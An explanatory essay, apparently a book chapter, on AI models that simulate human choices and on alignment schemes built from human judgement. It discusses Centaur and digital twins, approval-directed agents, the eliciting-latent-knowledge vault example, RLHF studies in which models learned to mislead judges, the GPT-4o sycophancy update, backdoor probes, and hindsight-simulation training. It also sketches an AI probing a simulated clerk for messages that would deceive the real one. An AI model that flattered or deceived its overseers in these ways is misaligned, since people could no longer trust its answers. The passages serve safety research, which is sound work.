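In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model fitted to the choices of 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and each of their roughly 180 choices. They then trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama, to predict only the choices in that text. Training changed only a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of the model.

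Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. It was also tested on experiments unlike those in its training data, and compared with Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table gives the average loss per choice in nats, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
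| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised models, though, because psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, while here each model had one set of parameters for all participants.

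In these tests, Centaur was given all the person's earlier choices, which a simulation has to do without. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its own choices back into the text. In the *horizon task*, a player has either one or six free choices between two slot machines, and trying the less familiar machine is more worthwhile with six. Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. In another task, some people repeat whichever choices were rewarded and others work out where each choice leads, and Centaur's runs included both strategies.

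### Predicting the next choice and playing the game

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why good prediction doesn't guarantee good simulation. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds, then the machines swap, and a player notices immediately and switches. The rule "she will repeat her last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after her first. But like the car that brakes only when the brake light is on, the rule just continues the previous action, so it never switches when it plays by itself.

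Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task like this. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama behaved more like the player it was meant to match, which was a standard learning algorithm rather than a person. This part of the study therefore shows that a model that predicts choices better can still simulate the player worse, but it doesn't measure how much Centaur's behavior differs from people's.

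Namazova and colleagues did use human data for the horizon task. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played alone, having more choices left didn't affect it the way it affects people. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play in the same task. Both results can be true because Binz and colleagues compared total scores and a measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine at each stage. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur also kept following old rules, and lost track of correct ones, much more often than people did.

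Namazova and colleagues ask only that a simulated participant, acting by itself, reproduce what people do. They don't think a simulator has to work as a mind does, and they compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

### Choices without thinking

Other critics asked what Centaur bases its predictions on. Xie and Zhu argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of its accuracy might come from patterns in the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. When they removed everything except the earlier choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J", Centaur mostly kept predicting what people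 had actually chosen, and beat the specialised models on all four.

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The result with "J" is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Centaur was meant to predict what a person would do, and the text showed that she had ignored the order many times, so it was reasonable to expect her to ignore it again. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, so it must have made some use of them.

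Oh and Gobet (2026) repeated the test more broadly in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They scaled accuracy so that 1 is the accuracy with the full text and 0 is chance.

| What the model could see | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
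| The layout, with what people saw and were told blanked out | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

So the models relied mainly on what the participants had seen and been told. Oh and Gobet also shuffled earlier rounds. This made almost no difference where the rounds were independent, but it mattered where each offer depended on the previous answer, as it should. They tested eight models with up to 14 billion parameters rather than Centaur itself, but trained them in nearly the same way. The result makes it unlikely that such models only continue a pattern.

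A model can use the right information without thinking like a person. Oh and Gobet say their models are not theories of cognition, because they don't explain how a choice is made. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method would fit any data with regularities, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone could give the same rating to a system that thinks and one that doesn't.

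Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it, and that its internal states predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. This suggests that training on choices made the model track something that brains also track. But in Science (2025), critics noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and respond at superhuman speed. People's limits shape how they think. The clerk double-checks account numbers because she knows that she can't hold many digits in her head, and a simulated clerk with no such limit might stop checking.

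How much a simulation's mistakes matter depends on how it is used. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), an automated system designs experiments about choices and runs them on 25 participants at a time, all simulated by Centaur. It then tests the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people, and the paper reports that such theories can carry over. Testing against real people catches Centaur's mistakes. A firm that acted on what its simulated clerk decided after an hour would have no such check unless the real clerk also spent an hour on the decision.

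### Copies of particular people

Centaur imitates people in general, but an AI meant to act as a specific person would needs a model of that person. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. TechRider's *Primele „societăți AI” prind viață* reports that the model was 85% accurate on a social survey. That figure is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, a score of 85% means the model matches only 68% of them. This is still impressive for a two-hour interview, but the survey covered what people think, which may differ from what they do.

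Park then co-founded Simile to build such agents commercially. According to Mediafax's *Un startup din Silicon Valley vrea să înlocuiască sondajele de opinie*, Simile raised $100 million for a model that it claims can predict human behaviour in any situation, and it works with the pharmacy chain CVS Health and the polling firm Gallup. By September 2026, the company was worth $2 billion and had built 400,000 *digital twins*, or simulated individuals, to help CVS get patients to take their medicine, according to 虎嗅网's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026). The article also reports that a rival, Aaru, reproduced a complex survey for the accounting firm EY in a day, but had wrongly forecast the 2024 US election. It names accuracy as one of the industry's main obstacles, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

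Independent tests of individual twins have been less encouraging. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University compared people with their digital twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

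A population of twins can look accurate while the individuals are wrong. Suppose 70% of clerks would phone about a suspicious invoice and 30% would hold it. If every twin phones, each has a 70% chance of matching its original, but no twin represents the clerks who would hold the invoice. If each twin instead chooses at random with those odds, the population has about the right proportions, but each twin has only a 58% chance of matching its original. The second version might satisfy a market researcher, but engineers who want to know what their own clerk would do can't use either.

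*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes giving models such as Centaur a person's age, nationality and questionnaire scores to simulate, for instance, a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task. Two months later, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 208,021 people in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Adding a person's details to the text had almost no effect on how well language models predicted their choices (between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model). The effect was no larger in experiments on child development, where age matters. Park's interviews contain much more information than a list of such details, which may be why they worked better.

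Binz and colleagues also found that the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting people. The loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Both effects are small, but in Alibaba's Qwen models the gap for instruction-following grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The gap was largest in tests of language and reasoning, perhaps because developers train assistants to give correct answers and people often give wrong ones. James Evans of the University of Chicago told TechRider that assistants' tendency to please makes them bad at reflecting people's contradictions and negative emotions. Further training can also improve prediction. On tasks new to both models, Centaur predicted people better than Llama did, by 0.28 standard deviations. But a firm that asks an ordinary chatbot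 to play its clerk is using a model that assistant training has made worse at predicting people.

### Long runs and strange situations

All these tests are short, but the proposals need simulated people to think for hours, years or centuries. In 2023, Park and colleagues filled a virtual town with 25 language-model characters who held conversations, formed friendships and organised events. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such characters lose coherence within hours of simulated time unless the program retrieves relevant memories for them and periodically has them reflect on their experience. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that even characters with a memory system reason worse over long runs and may grow more alike. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, but nobody has validated a simulated person over even a year.

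Small errors in a simulation add up over a long run, as they do for the imitator driving a car. If a simulated clerk slowly became someone the real clerk would not have become, the engineers might not be able to tell. Real people also change over ten years, and the engineers would have no real clerk who had spent those years the same way to compare with the simulation. If Byrnes is right that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning, the simulation would also miss changes the real person would have gone through.

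Unfamiliar situations cause errors sooner. When Oh and Gobet tested their eight main models on new people in familiar experiments, the losses were between 0.51 and 0.54 nats. On 18 new experiments, they ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and only three of the study's 14 trained models did better than the best model without training on human choices. These were still laboratory tasks with a few buttons to press. It would be much stranger for a simulated clerk to find out that it is the 600,000th copy, with an hour to live and a question to answer about somebody else's question. The real clerk might behave oddly in that situation, so even a perfect simulation might too.

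### Deceiving the simulated person

Simulating somebody accurately also makes it easier to manipulate her. A fraudster who telephones the clerk gets one attempt before she becomes more careful, but a simulated clerk forgets every attempt when restarted. Suppose one in 10,000 plausible messages would persuade her that a false account number was genuine. An AI that tried 50,000 messages on the simulation would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that worked, and could then send it to the real clerk.

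If engineers train the AI to produce answers that the simulated clerk approves of, training will favour whatever wins her approval, including flattery and subtle errors, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive her. Yudkowsky made this point about amplification. He expected a system much smarter than the copies inside it to find ways of getting high marks from them, because people are not secure systems.

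Indirect normativity seems safer in this respect, since the person exists only in a definition and the AI can't send her messages. But she has centuries to think, and she may try to predict what the AI will do with her answer. Its behaviour can then influence her conclusions through her predictions, so it might have reason to behave in whatever way would lead her to choose an easy goal. She could avoid this by not thinking about the AI at all. Christiano thought the simulated people might eventually understand the theory well enough to reason about the AI safely.

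### If the copy is somebody

A detailed enough simulation might have experiences of its own. *Functionalism* is the view that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. If functionalism is true, an emulation that worked as the clerk's brain does would also be conscious. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* criticizes Centaur's supporters for assuming functionalism without defending it. People who reject functionalism may think that no program could suffer.

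If the firm ran ten copies of an emulated clerk for an hour on each of 200 invoices a day, the copies would together live through 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, every day. Each copy would remember a home and a family, work for an hour and then stop. The real clerk might agree to be copied, but it isn't obvious that she could agree on the copies' behalf.

Evidence about whether the copy was conscious would have to come from how the simulation works, because asking the copy wouldn't settle it. A model trained to give the clerk's answers will answer yes because she would, and a lookup table with the right entry would give the same answer. A predictor that arrives at her decisions by a process quite different from hers gives us less reason to worry about its welfare than an emulation does, but it is also less likely to match what she would decide after an hour's thought.

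## When training on human judgement produces a simulator of the judge

Engineers can also build a model of a person unintentionally. If they train a system on her judgements of its work instead of on her actions, it may learn to predict what she will think, because that is one way to score well.

Even for a routine invoice, the clerk might approve of something she wouldn't do herself. She would respond to the £4,800 invoice with its new account number by phoning the supplier. But she might give a higher rating to software that first checked the age of the sender's email domain, found that it was three days old, and then phoned. She would never have thought of checking the domain, though she would see the point at once. A system optimised for her approval can therefore do better work than she does, but it can also do bad work that she approves of by mistake.

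### The approval-directed agent

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed using approval as the standard for choosing actions. As in his imitation game, Hugh is the human and Arthur is the AI. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano acknowledged that this seems to limit Arthur to the ability of whichever of the two is weaker, since an action has to look good to both. If Arthur plays chess, it will make the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. But Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he doesn't have to be present while Arthur works, and Arthur can predict how he would judge under much better conditions than he has in real life. The hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur has to make in a second, with powerful computers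 and a staff of assistants to help him.

Hugh could also judge much smaller choices, rating each decision about which line of play to examine next instead of the final chess move. A chess program makes a huge number of these decisions, and a mediocre player who thought carefully about every one might play a very strong game. Arthur could then help Hugh become a better judge, and the improved Hugh could oversee a more capable Arthur. Christiano thought Hugh's values would probably not change much over a few hours of imagined reflection, because that is close enough to ordinary life. He was less confident about his earlier proposal, which relied on centuries of such reflection.

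The agent's behaviour depends on how Hugh rates its actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect the stakes. If he gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour.

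Christiano expected this design to fail gracefully. If Hugh rated carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved, perhaps unknowingly, of actions that hid the problem. Christiano recognised that an agent maximising approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. He suggested applying the same standard to Arthur's internal reasoning, so that Arthur would look for such actions only if Hugh approved of looking for them. This would help only if Hugh could judge the steps of the reasoning better than the final action, since otherwise he would misjudge the steps in the same way.

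### A diamond and a tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines what happens when an AI system understands a situation better than the person judging it. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond and has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI can operate it. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

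Suppose one sequence lets a thief put a convincing picture of the room in front of the camera and take the diamond. The predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal, so a person watching it would approve. But the predictor may correctly predict that a corner of the picture will come loose the following week. To do this, it must represent the picture somewhere in its calculations. This is *latent knowledge*, information that a model uses to make predictions but doesn't report.

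Engineers could try to solve this by attaching a second part to the predictor, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it would answer honestly in harder ones. Two very different reporters could answer every training question correctly. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that instead.

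The table shows their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens and takes it | A hand, then darkness | No | No | No |
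| A thief puts up a perfect picture and takes it | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If the engineers train only on cases like the first three, both reporters have the same loss, so training does not favour the direct translator. If the training data also include cases like the last, labelled with the person's answer, the human simulator has the lower loss. For example, if a thief fooled the labeller in 5 of 1,000 videos, the direct translator would agree with 995 of the labels and the human simulator with all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels are free of errors, to show that the problem exists even then.

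A human simulator doesn't need to contain anything like the emulated clerk, because it only has to reproduce her conclusions. If the engineers rely on its answers to choose plans, they still have their original problem, because people will still approve of a plan that tampers with the camera.

### Labels from somebody who knows

Christiano and colleagues try a series of solutions and look for a plausible case in which each would fail. One solution is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the person watching the video. A trusted operator runs the vault and tries to fool a colleague who is watching. The operator then labels the video, since he knows what he did.

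Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes the diamond is safe. The label is "gone", so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful human observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would agree with the operator every time, but it would still fail if the AI used a weakness that no human could think of, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent to people. The operator could use AI assistants to learn more physics, which would expose some of these simulators. But training assistants to explain everything the predictor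 has learned might take much more computation than training the predictor did. If the engineers don't have that much computation, the reporter can simulate the best-informed observer their computation allows and still fail when the AI does something that observer would miss.

### A penalty for waiting to see the video

Another solution is to distinguish the two reporters by how they reach their answers, since the labels can't. A human simulator needs the video to work out what the person will see, and the predictor calculates the video last. The direct translator needs only the diamond's location, which the predictor works out earlier. So the engineers could penalise a reporter for its own computation and for the computation behind every part of the predictor that it reads. If a theft happened ten minutes into an hour-long video, the translator could answer after the predictor had worked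 through ten minutes, while the simulator might need all sixty to work out whether the person would find a clue.

This fails when the predictor can infer what the person will believe before it can infer what is true. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera in the fifth minute, so that it will show a diamond whatever happens, and decides in the tenth whether to steal the diamond. After five minutes, a reporter can infer that the person will believe the diamond is safe, but the direct translator has to wait another five minutes to infer whether it is. So a reporter is faster if it outputs "yes" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or the person is sure to think it is. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training examples, the penalty can favour a dishonest reporter.

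These counterexamples show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however a network represented the world, a much stricter requirement than working in practice. They thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would simply learn to be honest, and that the time penalties could be improved. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

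The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe an idea that uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical videos. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator has to answer the same way for both, so the engineers reward reporters whose answers differ. This rules out the simplest human simulator. But a reporter could also earn the reward by changing its answer based on an irrelevant difference between the worlds, so the reward alone can't guarantee honesty.

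### People judging a trained model

The vault is imaginary, but researchers have tested whether training on human judgement makes real models more convincing without making the models more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to further train models that had already learned to imitate good answers and programs. One set of models answered questions about long passages and gave an argument for each answer. The researchers trained these with a reward model based either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general chat preferences. Another model wrote Python programs.

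People then judged 250 outputs on each task from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Judges wrong, before | Judges wrong, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task judgements | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
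| Questions, chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | – | 18.3 points higher |

People approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. In the top row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The question-answering models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programs were harder to read and often passed the judges' own tests while failing others. This is less surprising because training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, which the team chose because their judges wrote only about two simple tests per program.

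The figures in the table are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, might explain much of the reported effect. They reran one experiment with the bugs corrected and found no evidence for the original claims. However, they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems.

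### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented commercial case began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing the user ahead of honesty or helpfulness. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

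OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and had not isolated the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

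OpenAI's tests before release also relied partly on users' approval. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The automated tests generally looked good too, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. Testing the model on more users in the same way would probably not have helped, because users who enjoy flattery rate it well in tests as well as in training.

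GPT-4o's behaviour does not show that it contained a human simulator in the strict sense. A model can learn to agree with users because agreement gets good ratings, without modelling what each user believes, and it may not represent the user's error internally. The same doubt applies to the models that Wen and colleagues trained, which were small and may have represented their bad arguments as sound. To find a human simulator, researchers would have to show that a model gave the answer a person would believe while its internal calculations contained a better one.

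### Looking for the answer inside the model

That requires looking at a model's internal state as well as its answers. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property, such as whether a program is flawed, from the numbers inside a network. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a certain trigger, a probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Wen and colleagues tried the same probing method on the models trained with RLHF, and it did no better than chance.

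The probe may have failed because it had learned to recognise the effects of the trigger, which the RLHF models didn't have. Or those models may not have represented their mistakes as mistakes, so there was nothing to detect. The result shows that a probe that works on a deliberately deceptive model may not work on one that becomes misleading by accident, but it doesn't show that latent knowledge is unreadable.

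Researchers at Anthropic have also deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, so that auditors can practise on it. They say this habit contributes to sycophancy in leading models. People who could test the model only from the outside failed to expose the habit, so the researchers offer the model as a benchmark for new auditing methods. Such a benchmark has the same limitation as the model with the trigger, because its creators know what they put into it.

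The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets a narrower goal than answering every question honestly. It aims to distinguish cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it forecasts only that the camera will show the diamond there, which would be enough for the vault's owner.

### Showing the judge what happens next

Another approach improves the judge by showing her the consequences of what she is judging. Christiano had listed hindsight among the advantages an imagined Hugh might have. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a training method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. After the AI gives advice, a simulated user acts on it, and a *world model* predicts what will happen. The judge gives her verdict after seeing this simulated result.

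Liang and colleagues' main example is a shopping chatbot. A buyer needs an 8K television, but all three on sale are 4K. The chatbot can see this, but the buyer can't. They give a purchase without the required feature a utility of −1 and no purchase a utility of 0. A suitable purchase has a utility of up to 1, depending on the price if the buyer cares about it.

Suppose the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K and leaves the buyer 90% sure of it. Her expected utility from buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so the lie scores higher if she rates the conversation immediately. If she rates it after the television arrives, the lie scores −1, which is lower than the honest answer's score.

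Real hindsight is slow, and it would mean letting people make bad decisions in order to train the chatbot, so the method uses simulated hindsight instead. If the world model gives a probability e that the television has 8K, the simulated purchase has an average utility of

e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

The lie therefore scores lower than honesty whenever e is below one half, so even a mediocre world model can discourage it. But e must not depend on what the chatbot said. If the conversation swayed the world model's prediction as much as the buyer's, e would rise to 0.9 and the lie would again score 0.8. Liang and colleagues keep the world model's prediction independent of the chatbot's output, for example by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. This prevents the chatbot's lies from affecting the prediction, although the prediction can still be wrong for other reasons.

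They trained small Llama models as chatbots for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as both the judge and the world model. When the judge gave immediate verdicts, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, eventually below zero in the shopping task. When the judge had simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

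They then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether a purchase met their needs.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating, out of 5 | Second rating, out of 5 | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdicts | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Verdicts after simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

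The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The chatbot trained on immediate verdicts made false claims in 80% of the scenarios, while the honest chatbot made none. However, there were only ten scenarios, and the participants chose questions from a menu and read replies prepared in advance. The method used to train the honest chatbot also improved scores on a general test of truthfulness, although the training covered only shopping.

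This method suits a shop, because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K. In the vault, simulating another hour of video would just show the judge more of the fake picture. The simulation would have to continue until somebody opened the vault, and the world model would have to predict that the pedestal would be empty. Hindsight can therefore reveal latent knowledge of a fact if that fact eventually affects something the judge can see. For the clerk's software, simulating the next month would expose a payment to a fraudster, because the real supplier would ring to ask for its money, but it would not expose a supplier who added £20 to every invoice if nobody ever checked.

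Hindsight also gives up some of the safety of approval. When Hugh rates an agent's actions, it has no reason to prefer an action for results he can't foresee. If he rates simulated results instead, the agent has a reason to find whatever plan leads to the best-looking future, even if he wouldn't understand the plan. It could also exploit mistakes in the world model. For example, if the world model wrongly gave one brand of television a 95% chance of having 8K, training would encourage the chatbot to recommend that brand.

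### Whether copying actions avoids the problem

An imitator trained only on what the clerk did gains nothing by making her believe something false, because her opinion of its work never enters the training. This fits the view Christiano took on Arbital, that imitation suits powerful systems and training on approval suits weak ones.

An AI trained to imitate a human copies her mistaken beliefs along with her actions. Suppose a guard does nothing as long as the camera shows a diamond, and a thief puts a fake picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A perfect imitator of the guard will also do nothing while the thief walks out with the diamond. If somebody asks the imitator whether the diamond is safe, it will say yes, because the guard would. A perfect imitator is therefore a human simulator by design when it answers questions. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry that it may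 become unclear whether a language model is explaining what it believes or predicting what a person would say.

If fraudsters fool the clerk with one fraudulent invoice in twenty, a faithful copy of her will also pay about one in twenty of them, and it won't look for ways to raise that number. But software trained on her approval might itself find ways to fool her that no fraudster had thought of.

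The firm can remove only the mistakes it finds in her records. Suppose she paid 100 fraudulent invoices, and the firm discovered 70 and deleted those payments from the training data. The other 30, probably the most convincing frauds, would remain labelled as good work. The imitator would learn to be suspicious of the clumsy frauds and to pay the rest. A fraud investigator could label more of them correctly, as the operator does in the vault, but only those the investigator can detect.

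The effects of the incentive to deceive can also return through the demonstrations. If the clerk takes advice from an assistant trained to win her approval, her records will include decisions the assistant talked her into, and an imitator will learn from them. Developers can pass on a model's habits more directly. According to OpenAI, the "ideal responses" its models learn to imitate come from people or from existing models. If an existing model has learned to flatter, its responses can teach flattery to a new model that has never received a rating.

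## Prediction and penalties measured side by side

Most experiments on predictors and penalised agents have tested only one of the two, but a few have run both on the same task. Games have given the clearest results, because researchers can measure both how often a program wins and how often it picks the move that a person picked.

### Predicting a chess player's next move

Maia is a chess program that predicts the move a person of a given skill will play. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They adapted the network design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind had trained through self-play, and trained their version on human games from the website Lichess, where players' skill ratings average about 1,525. They built nine Maia models, training each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band.

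They measured the *match rate*, the share of positions in which a program's first choice was the move the person played. No program can reach 100%, because players of equal skill choose differently. If 60% of them would take a pawn and 40% would retreat, the best possible predictor matches 60% of them. Each band's test had about 500,000 positions. It left out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

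| Program | Best match rate | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Stockfish is a conventional chess engine, and Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero. Chess websites usually create weaker opponents by limiting how far ahead Stockfish looks, but this doesn't make it play like a weaker person. The deepest search predicted even weak players' moves better than nearly all the shallower searches did, although it plays far better than those players. A program can therefore win as often as a person does while playing quite differently.

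Maia also predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did. Reproducing such mistakes is useful in a practice opponent, but a firm might not want a copy of its clerk to make the clerk's mistakes. *Maia-2* (2024) presents a successor that replaces the separate models with one.

### Search that stays close to the imitator

Maia chooses a move without looking ahead. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a search through possible continuations, the rate at which it matched human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues used different settings and found that search raised the match rate.

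They also wanted to correct a weakness in Maia's play. The model trained on players rated 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. The weakest Maia models, however, seem to beat the players they imitate if they always play their most probable move, because players make different odd mistakes and averaging removes them.

The search repeatedly chooses a move to explore, scoring each move by its estimated value plus a bonus proportional to the probability that the imitator gives it. The bonus shrinks as the program explores the move more often. At the end, the program favours the moves it explored most. A setting, c, controls the size of the bonus. The program plays like the imitator when c is very large and plays the move with the highest estimated value when c is near zero. Grill and colleagues had already shown that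 this procedure approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty for departing from the imitator, so c acts much like the weight β in the penalised objective.

The table shows match rates with 50 explored lines of play per move. The Go model learned from about 73,000 professional games.

| Players predicted | Imitator alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
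| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small, but the standard errors are only about 0.1 points. The program also became far stronger, and at some settings it won over 90% of its games against the imitator while still predicting people's moves better than the imitator did. The imitator picked its moves at random according to its own probabilities, so it must have played some poor moves, and Jacob and colleagues didn't test the search against people. Still, over a range of settings, there was no trade-off between strength and likeness to humans. The trade-off appeared only when c was small enough for the program to move far from human play.

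Trying to win makes a program better at predicting people, probably because people are trying to win too and good players look ahead. The best gain in prediction rose from 0.2 points for players rated 1100 to 1.1 points for those rated 1900. An imitator trained only on the moves people made has to learn the results of their planning position by position, whereas search can compute some of them.

### Why conventions matter with seven players

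In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support an attack by a neighbouring unit, even one that belongs to another player, and few players get far without help from others. In the *no-press* version, players can communicate only through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

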